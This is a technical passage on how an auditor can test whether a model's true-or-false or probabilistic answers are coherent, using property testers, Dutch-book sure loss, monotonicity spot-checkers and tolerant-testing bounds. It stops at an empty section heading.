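Suppose a model asserts that if Ann comes to the party, Ben comes; that if Ben comes, Carl stays away; and that if Ann comes, Carl comes. Ann can't come, because Carl would then have to both come and stay away. A single chain of implications shows the same thing. Every implication also holds backwards with both sides negated, so "if Ben comes, Carl stays away" becomes "if Carl comes, Ben stays away". The chain then runs from "Ann comes" to "Carl comes", "Ben stays away" and "Ann stays away". If another chain leads from "Ann stays away" to "Ann comes",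 no guest list satisfies the rules. Every unsatisfiable set of two-literal rules contains two such chains, one from some statement to its negation and one back.

Yoshida's tester looks for such a pair in four steps:

1. Pick a random rule and one of its two literals, and start from the negation of that literal, for example "Ann comes".
2. Follow random chains of implications from "Ann comes" in two separate batches, and do the same from "Ann stays away". The average length of a chain is proportional to log N.
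3. Compare the ends of the chains in the two batches from "Ann comes". If one chain ends at "Carl comes" and another at "Carl stays away", run the second backwards and join the two, which gives a chain from "Ann comes" to "Ann stays away". Look for a match between the other two batches in the same way.
4. If both comparisons succeed, reject and print the two chains. Otherwise, start again from another random rule, and accept if no attempt succeeds.

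The √N comes from the same birthday effect as before, since the tester compares every endpoint in one batch with every endpoint in the other. The tester has one-sided error, and the number of queries it needs grows as N^(1/2+ν), where ν can be any positive number, although the constants depend on the choice. (A tester that also has to accept nearly satisfiable sets of rules needs more.)

The hard part is choosing the rules at random in the right proportions. If every rule is equally likely, the chains may rarely reach both a statement and its negation. Yoshida gives each rule a weight, computed from the rules near it, so that each statement carries almost the same total weight as its negation. The proof's constants make this impractical. If every assignment breaks at least 10% of the rules, computing one weight can involve rules more than 10⁴⁰ steps away. An auditor could still run the chains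 with equal weights. Any contradiction they found would be genuine, but finding none would not prove that the beliefs are nearly coherent.

### Rules that conflict only in large numbers

Bogdanov, Obata and Trevisan (2002) proved in *A Linear Lower Bound on the Query Complexity of Property Testing Algorithms* that three-literal rules need a number of queries proportional to N. When the auditor knows the rules and tests answers, three answers are always enough to show a violation, but when the model supplies the rules, a contradiction may not appear until the auditor has read a very large number of them.

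The construction also uses parity rules. Suppose a model has a million statements and 5 million rules, each about three statements chosen at random. A coin toss for each rule decides whether an even or an odd number of its statements must be true. Any particular assignment of true and false to the statements satisfies each rule with probability one half, so it will almost certainly break close to half of them. There are 2^1,000,000 assignments, but the chance that a particular one breaks fewer than 20% of the rules is so small that almost certainly none of them does. The model would then have to give up at least a million rules before any assignment could satisfy the rest.

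Yet any 50 of these rules can almost certainly be satisfied together. If a small set of rules were contradictory, we could remove rules until taking away any one more would end the contradiction. Every remaining statement would then appear in at least two rules, because if a statement appeared in only one, we could satisfy all the other rules first and then choose that statement's value to satisfy the last one. So if r rules remained, their 3r places would hold at most 1.5r different statements. But the rules are random and spread over a million statements, and counting the possible groups shows that, with probability above 99%, no group of up to 50 rules overlaps that much.

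An auditor who reads 50 of these rules, in any order, therefore can't find a contradiction. The limit grows in proportion to the size of the collection, reaching 50,000 rules for a billion statements. Allowing the tester to reject satisfiable sets occasionally doesn't help. Bogdanov and colleagues compare these rules with a satisfiable set, made by picking a secret assignment and choosing "even" or "odd" in each rule to match it. Within any small group of rules, the pattern of evens and odds is a series of fair coin tosses in both cases, so a tester that reads only a small group can't tell the two sets apart.

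Fei extended this in October 2025 to every type of rule with unbounded width. Width measures how many statements a solver has to consider together. A solver can list the possible answers for every small group of statements, then repeatedly cross off those that break a rule or don't fit with any remaining answer for a neighbouring group. A type of rule has bounded width if this procedure exposes every contradiction using groups of some fixed size. Single statements are enough for Horn rules, and two-literal rules only require checking pairs against each third statement, but no fixed size is enough for parity rules over three statements.

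Fei's proof uses an algebraic theorem that any type of rule with unbounded width can imitate equations much like the parity rules. Hard sets of equations can therefore be turned into hard sets of these rules. If P and NP differ, the result covers every type of rule for which finding a satisfying assignment is NP-hard, including three-colouring a map or graph. Fei asked whether all bounded-width rules can be tested with a number of queries that is a vanishing share of N. Yoshida's tester does this for two-literal rules, but the general question remains open.

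## When the answers are probabilities

So far the model has mostly answered true or false. It could instead give a probability, such as 0.7 for "the city will have more than 500 thousand people". The rules that connect statements then become rules about numbers. For example, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Answers can now break a rule by 0.001 or by 0.9, so we need to measure the size of contradictions as well as count them.

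### Betting against the model

In 1937 Bruno de Finetti treated stated probabilities as prices. If a model gives a statement a probability of 0.40, a bettor can pay the model 0.40 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The bettor can also sell the model such a ticket for 0.40, and can trade any fraction of a ticket.

A world assigns true or false to every statement without breaking a rule. The stated probabilities are coherent if we can assign probabilities to the worlds so that, for each statement, the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true add up to its stated probability. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out de Finetti's theorem that stated probabilities are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book, which is a combination of bets at those probabilities that makes a profit in every world.

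The sure loss is the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee. To compute it, let pᵢ be the stated probability of statement i, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, with sales counted as negative. For each possible world, let wᵢ be 1 if statement i is true and 0 if it is false. The bettor's profit in that world is the sum of bᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ) over all statements. The bettor chooses the bᵢ to maximize the smallest profit across all worlds, while keeping the sum of the |bᵢ| to at most 1. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly if there aren't too many worlds.

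Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by its recent standard deviation. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a result between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a result between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a result between −1 and 1, although the first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833.

A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each part, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the whole for 0.2722. If the result lies between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third on one of the parts and pays out a third on the whole. Otherwise no ticket pays. The bettor keeps about 0.0111 either way, which is the sure loss.

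It is also the smallest change that repairs the answers, if we measure a repair by its largest single change. Raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 closes the gap, and any repair has to change at least one of the three by that much. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the two quantities are always equal. Imagine a game in which the bettor chooses the stakes and an opponent chooses the probabilities of the worlds. The bettor wants the expected profit to be high, and the opponent wants it to be low. By the minimax theorem, the result under best play is the same whoever moves first:

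- If the bettor moves first, the opponent replies by putting all the probability on the bettor's worst world. The bettor can therefore secure exactly the sure loss.
- If the opponent moves first, the chosen probabilities of the worlds give a coherent probability for every statement. The bettor replies by putting the whole stake on the statement where the model's figure differs most from the coherent one. The opponent therefore picks the coherent set whose largest difference from the model's answers is as small as possible.

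Rounding coherent probabilities to four decimal places changes each by at most 0.00005, so it can't cause a sure loss larger than that. If A implies B but A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.6, the smallest repair moves both to 0.75, so the sure loss is 0.15, or half the gap.

Andrews also concludes from the "if and only if" that answers with a sure loss of zero will pass every other test that coherent believers always pass, because some assignment of probabilities to worlds produces all of those answers. In their basic test, Andrews and Sarkar divide the possible returns into four ranges and ask about every combination of ranges except the impossible event and the certain one, which makes 14 events. If the linear program gives a sure loss of zero for those 14 answers, separate checks on their sums and implications would be redundant. But an answer about a different event could still contradict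 them.

Incoherence also reduces accuracy, as it did for true-or-false answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier result about squared error, a common way to score forecasts. If we replace the stated probabilities with the coherent set that minimises the sum of squared changes, the total squared error falls by at least that sum, whatever turns out to be true. In the implication pair above, both answers move by 0.15, so the total squared error falls by at least 0.045.

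### What pairs leave out

Suppose a model gives probability 1/2 to each of three statements, A, B and C. It also gives probability 1 to "exactly one of A and B is true", and to the same claim about each of the other two pairs. The probabilities for A, B and "exactly one of A and B is true" are coherent together, because B could be true exactly when A is false. The same holds for each of the other pairs.

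Yet the sure loss is 1/3. At least two of A, B and C must have the same truth value, so at most two of the "exactly one" claims can be true. A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each claim collects 1 and pays out at most 2/3. No bettor can guarantee more, because lowering the probabilities of the three claims to 2/3 makes the answers coherent. They then match the probabilities for a world picked at random from the six in which A, B and C don't all have the same truth value.

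The model has given six answers, which form 15 pairs and 20 triples. All the pairs are coherent, and so are 19 of the triples. The incoherent triple consists of the three "exactly one" claims, and an auditor who compares each claim only with its own parts will never check it.

In a larger circle of statements, a check must cover more answers to find the incoherence. For example, a model could give probability 1/2 to each of 101 statements arranged in a circle, and probability 1 to the claim "exactly one of these two is true" for each pair of neighbours. True and false can't alternate all the way round an odd circle, so at most 100 of the 101 claims can hold together. But any 100 of the model's answers are coherent, because they leave out at least one claim and the alternation can break there.

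The sure loss in this example is only 1/101, but a large one can be just as hard to detect. The last section described 5 million random parity rules about a million statements, where every assignment breaks at least a fifth of the rules. If a model gives each rule probability 1, a bettor who sells it an equal share of a ticket on every rule collects 1 and pays out at most 0.8. The model's sure loss is at least 0.2, even though any 50 of its answers are almost certainly coherent together.

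Dragonevskiy arranges such checks by size, restating older results. A k-statement check runs the linear program on a group of at most k statements, and the k-statement sure loss is the largest sure loss among these checks. It can't fall as k increases, and it equals the full sure loss when k = N. In Dragonevskiy's version, each group must also match a rule of inference, such as a statement and its negation for k = 2, or two statements and their conjunction for k = 3, so whether the checks include the triple above depends on the auditor's list of rules.

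For any fixed k, the total work grows only as a power of N, but it becomes impractical even for small k when N is large. A million statements form 500 billion pairs and about 170 million billion triples. The full check is difficult for a different reason, because the number of worlds can grow exponentially. Dividing each day's return into four ranges gives 256 worlds over four days and about 10¹⁸ over thirty.

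Deciding whether a set of stated probabilities is coherent is NP-complete. Suppose a model gives probability 1 to each of many three-literal rules. Its answers are coherent exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies every rule, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-complete problem. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve all such cases in time polynomial in the number of statements. Coherence can be much easier to verify once someone has found a proof. If n stated probabilities are coherent, some mixture of at most n + 1 worlds reproduces them, and anyone can check that mixture.

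Adding statements can raise the sure loss but never lower it, because a bettor can always ignore the new ones. The sure loss on a sample is therefore a lower bound on the sure loss for the whole collection. If two groups of statements have no logical connection, the sure loss on both together is the larger of their separate sure losses, so even a million coherent answers to unrelated statements would not reduce the sure loss from one incoherent pair.

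This makes the sure loss a poor target for a random sample. Suppose that, among a million statements, one has probability 0.9 but implies another with probability 0.6, and everything else is coherent. The sure loss is 0.15, but a sample that misses this pair does not detect it. Sampling is better suited to distances that depend on many answers.

### A thousand thresholds with the neighbours swapped

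When implications are the only rules, checking every pair of statements is enough to detect any incoherence. Suppose that every statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. We can pick a number t at random between 0 and 1 and accept every statement with a probability above t. Every choice of t gives a coherent true-or-false table, and a statement with probability 0.7 comes out true 70% of the time. The stated probabilities are therefore an average of coherent tables, so they are coherent.

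On the ladder of 1,000 statements of the form "the city will have more than k thousand people", coherence thus means the probability never rises as k increases. Suppose a model starts with coherent answers of 0.999 for "more than 1 thousand", 0.998 for "more than 2 thousand", and so on down to 0 for "more than 1,000 thousand". We then swap the first answer with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on.

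Each of the 500 swapped pairs is violated, and no two of them share a statement, so at least 500 answers have to change. Changing one answer in each pair to match the other is enough, so the distance to coherence is one half. But all other pairs are still in the right order, so only 500 of the closure's 499,500 pairs, or 0.1%, are violated. Finding a contradiction with 95% probability therefore takes 2,992 random closure pairs.

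On the earlier true-or-false ladder, random closure pairs found a contradiction at once and random neighbours almost never did. The reverse happens here, where half the neighbouring pairs are violated. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of incoherence to expect could split the checks between neighbours and the closure, but this can fail too. Suppose that on a ladder of a million statements, the model swaps blocks of a thousand neighbouring answers instead of single answers. Half the answers still have to change, but only 0.05% of the neighbouring pairs and 0.1% of the closure pairs are violated. Among pairs exactly a thousand steps apart, about half are violated.

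### Checking pairs at every scale

The spot-checker, a tester from 1998, covers every distance between statements. Seshadhri and Gray present two versions.

The first is based on binary search. The auditor picks a random statement and searches for it on the ladder, comparing it with the middle statement, then with the middle of the half that contains it, and so on. The statement passes if its probability is in the right order relative to that of every middle statement it is compared with. These comparisons are the shortcut pairs described earlier, but the auditor makes all of one statement's comparisons together.

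The earlier argument for shortcuts applies here. Two statements that pass can't conflict, so by the covering rule, at least εN statements fail if the table is ε-far from coherent.

Each search therefore finds a contradiction with probability at least ε. At ε = 10%, 29 searches are enough for 95% confidence. A search on a ladder of 1,000 statements reads at most 10 answers, so the test takes at most 290 queries. The maximum rises to 580 queries for a million statements and 870 for a billion. On the ladder with swapped neighbours, one statement in each swapped pair lies on the search path to the other, so each search has a 50% chance of finding a contradiction.

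The second version compares separate pairs at random scales. In each round, the auditor does the following:

1. Pick a random statement.
2. Pick a random whole number k between 1 and log₂ N, and a random direction, up or down.
3. Compare the statement with a random one at most 2ᵏ steps away in that direction.

To see why this works, call a statement heavy if it conflicts with at least half the statements in some stretch of the ladder beginning at that statement. If two statements conflict, any statement between them must conflict with at least one of the two, because its probability can't be in the right order relative to both. One of the two therefore conflicts with at least half of the stretch between them and is heavy. So every violated pair contains a heavy statement, and there must be at least εN heavy statements.

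A round picks a heavy statement with probability at least ε, a suitable scale with probability 1/log₂ N, and the right direction with probability 1/2. Because the scales double, the chosen one can be up to twice as long as the right stretch, so the chance of then hitting a conflicting statement is at least 1/4. A round therefore finds a conflict with probability at least ε/(8 log₂ N). The number of queries is again proportional to (log N)/ε, with a larger constant than for binary search.

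*Lp-Testing* (Berman, Raskhodnikova and Yaroslavtsev, 2014) gives a nearly matching lower bound, so when answers can take any value, no choice of questions removes the logarithm. But models often round their probabilities. If the answers take at most r different values, a tester in *Parameterized Property Testing of Functions* (Pallavoor, Raskhodnikova and Varma, 2017) needs only about (log r)/ε queries, however long the ladder is.

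Suppose a model answers in whole percentages, so there are r = 101 possible answers, and ε = 10%. The tester marks 2r/ε + 1 = 2,021 evenly spaced statements and runs a spot-checker on only those. If the marked statements are coherent, the probability can change in at most 100 of the 2,020 gaps between them. In every other gap, both ends have the same probability, so every statement in between must have it too. The tester therefore also compares random statements with the marked ones on either side. If the auditor has only a log of randomly chosen statements, the auditor needs about √r/ε of them.

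### Counting the size of each error

The swapped answers differ by only 0.001, which would hardly matter to most users. But the distance to coherence depends only on how many answers have to change, so a change this small counts as much as a large one.

Berman and colleagues use a family of distances that account for how much each answer changes. To compare a table with a coherent one, they raise the size of each change to the power p, average the results and take the p-th root. The Lₚ distance is the smallest value this gives for any coherent table. L₁ uses the average change, and L₂ uses the root-mean-square change. As p grows, the distance approaches the largest single change, which is the sure loss. Counting changed answers corresponds to L₀, which equals L₁ when the answers are true or false.

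Here is how three versions of the 1,000-statement ladder compare:

| Model's answers | Answers that must change | Average change needed | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours swapped | 50% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| "More than 500 thousand" given 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Whole ladder in reverse order | 99.9% | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The first two models need the same average change, but one has many tiny errors and the other has a single large one. Which is worse depends on how the answers are used. The sure loss matters most if someone can choose which answers to bet on, but someone who asks random questions may care more about the average.

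If we measure the average change, the log N disappears. Berman and colleagues prove that about 1/ε random statements are enough on a ladder of any length, or about 1/ε² if we measure the root-mean-square change. Their proof reduces the problem to true-or-false answers by again accepting every statement with a probability above t. The average change needed to make the probabilities coherent equals the resulting table's distance from coherence, averaged over all t. So if the average change is at least ε, the table for some t is at least ε-far from coherent.

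It takes few samples to expose a true-or-false ladder that is ε-far. The εN/2 accepted statements with the highest thresholds must all have higher thresholds than the εN/2 rejected statements with the lowest. Otherwise, we could cut the ladder at a point with fewer than εN/2 accepted statements above it and fewer than εN/2 rejected ones below it, and repair the table by changing those answers, fewer than εN in total. So any sample with a statement from each group contains a contradiction.

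At ε = 10%, 72 random statements include members of both groups with probability at least 95%. The two statements that conflict after the cut at t also conflict in the original table, because the one with the higher threshold has a probability above t and the other does not. The auditor can therefore compare the 72 probabilities directly, without knowing t. If they are all in order, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, that the answers need an average change of 0.1 or more, though half of them might still need changes of 0.001.

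In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use probes to estimate how strongly a language model treats each of two statements, and a conditional linking them, as true, false or neither. They then compute the root-mean-square change needed to make the nine resulting numbers coherent. They do this separately for each pair of statements, so contradictions that appear only in larger groups don't affect the result.

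### When the parts almost add up

An auditor who ignores small violations has to consider whether they accumulate, as they can on a ladder. In the reversed ladder in the table, the model gives "more than k thousand" a probability of k/1000. Each neighbouring pair is out of order by only 0.001, but the probability climbs from 0.001 to 1 when it should never rise. Dragonevskiy proves that if each step of a derivation may lower the probability by up to δ, and no step needs a further premise, the conclusion after n steps is at most nδ less probable than the starting point. The reversed ladder reaches that limit.

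Consider an experiment with n possible outcomes. An event is any set of outcomes, so there are 2ⁿ events. If two events A and B share no outcome, the probability of "A or B" should be the sum of their probabilities. Suppose every such check is off by at most Δ. Splitting an event with 500 outcomes into single outcomes, one at a time, takes 499 checks, so the errors could add up to 499Δ.

A measure here gives each outcome a number and each event the sum of its outcomes' numbers. Nigel Kalton and James Roberts proved in 1983 that if the model gives the impossible event 0 and every check on two disjoint events is off by at most Δ, some measure is within CΔ of the model's answer on every event, where C doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. They showed that C is at most 44.5. *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant* (Ho and Kania, 2026) lowered the best published bound from 38.8 to 18.70835.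 *Approximate modularity* (Gnacik, Guzik and Kania, 2020) had already shown that C can't be less than 3.

The proof subtracts the closest measure and studies the errors that remain. Let M be the size of the largest error. For simplicity, suppose a large collection of events all have error exactly +M, and no outcome belongs to more than about 10% of them. One step in Ho and Kania's proof cuts each event into four pieces, some possibly empty, and combines the pieces 12 at a time to form a third as many new events. An expander graph, a sparse network in which every small group of points has many neighbours, gives a way to do this without putting overlapping pieces in the same new event.

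Each cut or join changes the total error by at most Δ. There are a third as many new events as old ones, with three cuts for each old event and 11 joins for each new one, so the total changes by at most 6⅔Δ per old event. The new events therefore have a total error of at least M − 6⅔Δ per old event. None can have an error above M, so their total is also at most M/3 per old event, which means M is at most 10Δ. In general, such a collection may not exist. Ho and Kania build an approximate one by intersecting events whose errors are close to the maximum, and the extra errors raise the constant to 18.7.

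The measure in the theorem can assign slightly negative numbers to some outcomes, and its total may not be 1. Removing the negative numbers and rescaling the rest gives a proper probability distribution that is at most about four times as far from the model's answers as the original measure. The sure loss is then at most about 75Δ. If every check is accurate to within 0.0001, the sure loss is below 0.0075. But if the checks are off by as much as 0.0334, as in the stock example, the bound is 2.5, which is too large to constrain numbers between 0 and 1. The theorem matters mainly because the constant doesn't grow with the number of outcomes.

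### Checking only some of the sums

Kalton and Roberts's theorem assumes that the auditor has checked every pair of disjoint events, and with 30 outcomes there are about 100 trillion such pairs. Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2016), in *Approximate Modularity Revisited*, had the same problem when they looked for functions that would raise the lower bound on a related constant. They had to check overlapping events too, which takes roughly 4ⁿ equations for n outcomes, and they could settle the worst case by direct verification only for four outcomes.

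A theorem by Bogdanov and Prakriya, in *Direct Sum and Partitionability Testing over General Groups* (2020), requires only most checks to pass. Each check starts with the model's probabilities for two random events. It then tosses a coin for each outcome that is in exactly one of the events and, on heads, moves that outcome to the other event. The check passes if the two new events have the same total probability as the original two, as they must when probabilities add up properly. If a share ρ of these checks fails, and ρ is below a certain constant, changing at most a share 4ρ of the answers makes them equal to a measure plus a fixed number. The bound doesn't depend on how many outcomes there are.

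However, each check requires exact equality. If a coherent model rounds its probabilities to whole percentages, about a third of the checks will fail, even though rounding changes each answer by at most 0.005. The theorem then gives no useful bound.

*Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (2022) allows for such errors, but in a different setting, where the function takes a list of n real numbers as input. Its tester uses about (1/ε) log(1/ε) queries, ignoring constants. It accepts functions that are within α of an additive one everywhere, and rejects those that differ from every additive function by more than a margin proportional to n^1.5 times α on more than a share ε of inputs. For 30 numbers, n^1.5 is about 164. Neither result covers the case an auditor is most likely to face, in which most sums of disjoint events are nearly right.

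When there are few outcomes, the auditor can test the model's probabilities against a specific measure. With 30 outcomes, the auditor asks for the probability of each one, checks that they add up to 1, and uses them to predict the probabilities of 299 random events. The auditor then asks for those 299 probabilities, which makes 329 queries in total. If all 299 answers are within 0.05 of the predictions, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the billion or so events have answers further than 0.05 from this measure.

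A nearly coherent model can still fail this test, because small errors in the 30 answers add up in the predictions. If the answers for 15 outcomes are each 0.01 too high and the other 15 are each 0.01 too low, the total is still 1, but the prediction for the event made up of the first 15 is 0.15 too high. Feige and colleagues reduce this problem by asking about larger, carefully chosen events, whose number is proportional to n, and working out a value for each outcome from the answers. If some measure is within Δ of the model on every event, their predictions are off by at most a constant times Δ times the square root of the number of outcomes in the event. They also cite a proof that no method can do much better in the worst case if its number of queries grows only as a power of n. In that case, the method's predictions for some events will be off by at least about Δ√n/log n, even though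 a measure within Δ of every answer exists.

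## Models that are never perfectly coherent

A model that answers a million questions will almost certainly contradict itself somewhere. A tester with one-sided error rejects as soon as it finds a contradiction, so if it runs for long enough, it rejects every real model. Suppose a model should label every combination of the clinic's 30 risk factors high-risk, but mislabels a random 0.1% of them. Changing 0.1% of its answers would make it coherent, yet the edge tester rejects it 36% of the time after 448 checks and 95% of the time after 3,000. The definition of a tester allows this because it doesn't require testers to accept tables that are only nearly coherent.

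Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004) defined a tolerant tester, which has two thresholds, ε₁ and ε₂, in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*. The tester must accept any table whose distance to coherence is at most ε₁ and reject any table whose distance is at least ε₂, each with probability at least 2/3. For distances in between, it may do either. A standard tester is the special case in which ε₁ is zero.

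Tolerant testing is essentially the same problem as estimating the distance. An auditor with a good enough estimate can compare it with the midpoint between the thresholds. In the other direction, an auditor can narrow down the distance by running a tolerant tester repeatedly with different thresholds. If implications are the only rules, the distance is at most 50%, because accepting everything and rejecting everything are both coherent. Suppose the tester can handle thresholds one percentage point apart. A run at 24.5% and 25.5% leaves a range at most 25.5 points wide, whichever verdict it gives. After six runs the range is less than two points wide. (Each run has to be repeated a few times to keep the total chance of error low.)

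### The price of tolerance

For n factors, the path tester described earlier needs about √n queries, ignoring its dependence on ε. Tolerant testers can need far more queries. *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2023) proves that a non-adaptive tolerant tester can need 2^(c·n^(1/4)/√ε) queries, for some positive constant c, when ε is at least 1/√n and both ε₁ and the gap between the thresholds are proportional to ε.

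The proof uses tables whose contradictions are far apart. In a simplified version, an adversary secretly divides the factors into a large group of control factors and a group of about √n action factors. Random lists of control factors sort the combinations into cells, like the cells in the lower bounds for adaptive testers. Within a cell, the answer depends on how many action factors the patient has:

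- Patients with few action factors get an answer chosen by a coin toss. In the nearly coherent tables, patients with many action factors get the same answer. In the tables that are far from coherent, they get the opposite one, so about half the cells accept "few" and reject "many".
- Patients in a narrow band between "few" and "many" always get a rejection, in both kinds of table.

The band prevents a tester from distinguishing the two kinds of table by adding one action factor at the boundary and checking whether the answer switches. It also makes the first kind slightly incoherent, since some cells accept "few" and reject the band. A standard tester may therefore reject both kinds, so only a tolerant tester has to distinguish them.

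To do that, the tester needs two combinations from the same cell on opposite sides of the band. It has no information about which factors are action factors, so if it changes enough factors to cross the band, it will almost certainly change a control factor on the cell's list and leave the cell. The chance that a given pair of queries succeeds falls exponentially with n^(1/4). This proof does not cover adaptive testers, which might learn which factors are safe to change. The near-√n bound that Chen and colleagues proved for adaptive standard testers in 2025 still applies, because every tolerant tester is also a standard tester.

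If c and ε are both 1, the bound is about 1,000 queries for 10,000 factors and 3.3 billion for a million factors, while √n is 100 and 1,000. For 30 factors the bound is about five queries, which is too low to be useful to an auditor. The bound is far below the number of statements, N = 2ⁿ, which has more than 300,000 digits for a million factors. Lange and Vasilyan (2023), in *Agnostic proper learning of monotone functions*, estimate the distance to within ε from about 2^(√n/ε) random answers, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. When ε is fixed, the number of queries a non-adaptive tester needs is therefore between 2^(n^(1/4)) and 2^(√n).

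That range had not narrowed by November 2026. In *Testable Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of robustness. Their tester can be designed on the assumption that all combinations count equally, but if they don't, it must abstain rather than give a wrong verdict. Non-adaptive tests of monotonicity that meet this requirement also need at least about 2^(n^(1/4)) queries. An auditor who cares about the clinic's actual mix of patients but doesn't know that mix has the same problem.

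### Rough estimates that stay cheap

An auditor who needs only a rough estimate of a model's distance from coherence can count how often the edge tester's checks fail instead of stopping at the first failure. Let the distance d be the smallest share of answers that must change to make the model coherent. Each answer appears in n neighbouring pairs, so changing a share d of the answers can repair at most a share 2d of the pairs. The failure rate is therefore at most 2d, and by the earlier theorem it is at least 2d/n. With 30 factors and a failure rate of 1%, the distance is between 0.5% and 15%.

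The range is wide because the failure rate doesn't show how much the violated pairs overlap. A few bad answers might each spoil 30 pairs, or many might each spoil one. Pallavoor, Raskhodnikova and Waingarten (2019), in *Approximating the Distance to Monotonicity of Boolean Functions*, reduce the uncertainty by choosing random subsets of the factors and counting violated pairs that share no statement. One way is to count a pair only if neither of its statements belongs to another violated pair along the chosen factors. The auditor can check this by asking about both statements' neighbours. If a bad answer spoils 16 pairs, looking at a random sixteenth of the factors leaves about one of those pairs.

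This reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest possible distance from n to about √n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of queries is polynomial in n and 1/α, where α is the smallest distance the estimate has to cover. Reducing the ratio much further takes far more queries. For example, Pallavoor and colleagues prove that a non-adaptive estimate within a factor of n^(1/4) takes more than 2^(n^(1/4)) queries in the worst case.

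### When the useful answers are a tiny share of the table

A tolerant test can need many queries even when a standard test needs only a few. Suppose a hall has n seats and n guests, and a model answers "which seat does this guest have?" in n − 1 wordings and "who has this seat?" in one. The model is coherent if its answers about guests are the same in every wording and match its answers about seats. A standard tester can pick a seat, ask who has it, and then ask which seat that guest has.

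A tolerant tester can't rely on the answers about seats. These answers make up only 1/n of the table, so if n is large, the tester has to accept a table in which all of them are wrong. It must then use the other answers to check whether many guests share a seat. By the birthday effect, finding two guests in the same seat can take about √n questions.

Fischer and Fortnow (2006), in *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, start from an example like this and build a property of true-or-false tables with the same weakness. Almost the whole table consists of copies of one string, which must have a property that is hard to test. The remaining entries, whose share of the table shrinks toward zero as the table grows, contain a proof that the string has this property, written so that a few random checks expose a false proof. A standard tester needs a constant number of queries,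 because it can check that the copies agree and then spot-check the proof. A tolerant tester has to accept a table whose proof has been erased, so it must test the string without the proof. This takes at least n^c queries for some positive constant c, where n is the size of the table.

Tolerance also requires more queries when the model supplies two-literal rules and the auditor tests whether they can all be true at once. Yoshida's tester for that problem can bring the number of queries as close to √N as we like, but the same paper shows that, for some fixed thresholds, a tolerant tester needs at least N^(1/2+c) queries for some constant c > 0.

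The hard cases are sets of rules of the form "Ann and Ben are in different rooms", in a house with only two rooms. Each rule becomes two rules written with "or": at least one of Ann and Ben is in the kitchen, and at least one is not. If both are in the same room, exactly one of the two "or" rules fails. The smallest number of "or" rules to remove therefore equals the smallest number of these pairs of people that have to share a room. Yoshida (2010), in *Lower Bounds on Query Complexity for Testing Bounded-Degree CSPs*, proved the bound for a slightly more general type of rule, which can also require two people to be in the same room. A tester must distinguish sets in which some arrangement satisfies nearly every rule from sets in which every arrangement breaks close to half of them. *Tolerant Testing for Bipartiteness and Unique Games* (2026) reviews earlier tolerant testers for rules like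 these. Those testers rely on assumptions about the graph's structure.

Distance is much easier to estimate in dense graphs. *Testing Implies Distance Estimation with Polynomial Loss* (Carenini and Seth, 2026) shows how to turn any tester for a dense graph property into a distance estimator whose number of queries is polynomial in the tester's number of queries and 1/ε. The method scores each possible repaired graph by the share of pairs changed, plus twice the probability that the tester would reject it. A repaired graph that is still far from having the property gets a penalty of at least 4/3, while the share of pairs changed is never more than 1, so the lowest score is close to the true distance. A random sample of points is enough to estimate that score. However, the dense model suits beliefs poorly.

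### Answers that change between runs

The testers require one fixed answer per statement, but an auditor who sees only a chatbot's text can't read one off. The simplest remedy is to define the model's belief about a statement as its most frequent answer or the mean of the probabilities it gives. Either definition produces a fixed table of beliefs, but the auditor can only estimate its entries.

Suppose a model accepts each statement in an implication pair 80% of the time, independently on each run. Its majority answers are coherent, but if the auditor asks about each statement once, the model accepts the first and rejects the second with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Noise alone could therefore produce a 16% failure rate even if all the model's majority answers are coherent. Noise can also hide real contradictions. If the model instead accepts the first statement 80% of the time and rejects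 the second 80% of the time, a single check misses the contradiction 36% of the time.

Asking seven times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of a wrong entry from 20% to 3.3%, and the false failure rate from 16% to 3.2%. Fifteen repetitions reduce the false failure rate to about 0.4%. If the model gives its majority answer with probability 1/2 + γ, then by Hoeffding's inequality, ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) repetitions keep the chance of a wrong entry below δ. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of getting all 1,000 entries correct can set δ to 0.05/1,000, which requires 57 repetitions per entry if the model gives its majority answer 80% of the time.

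The number of repetitions needed rises quickly as the model gets closer to accepting a statement half the time. For a 5% chance of error, a statement that the model accepts 60% of the time needs about 65 repetitions, and one that it accepts 51% of the time needs about 6,800. Reporting statements like the second as undecided makes more sense than continuing to ask.

Probabilities have a similar problem when two of them are close. Suppose each stated probability follows a bell curve around its mean, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If A implies B and their mean probabilities are 0.50 and 0.52, a single reading of each puts them in the wrong order 39% of the time. Reducing that to 5% requires averaging 34 readings of each.

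On the ladder of 1,000 city populations, where neighbouring probabilities differ by 0.001, almost half the neighbouring pairs and about 5% of random closure pairs would look violated even if the mean probabilities were perfectly coherent. Getting a neighbouring pair in the right order 95% of the time would take about 13,500 readings of each statement.

An auditor can instead ignore violations smaller than some margin. With one reading per statement, a margin of 0.22 keeps false violations below one in a thousand. With 25 readings per statement, a margin of 0.044 is enough. Contradictions smaller than the margin go undetected, so the report should state the margin.

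### Proving that many answers have to change

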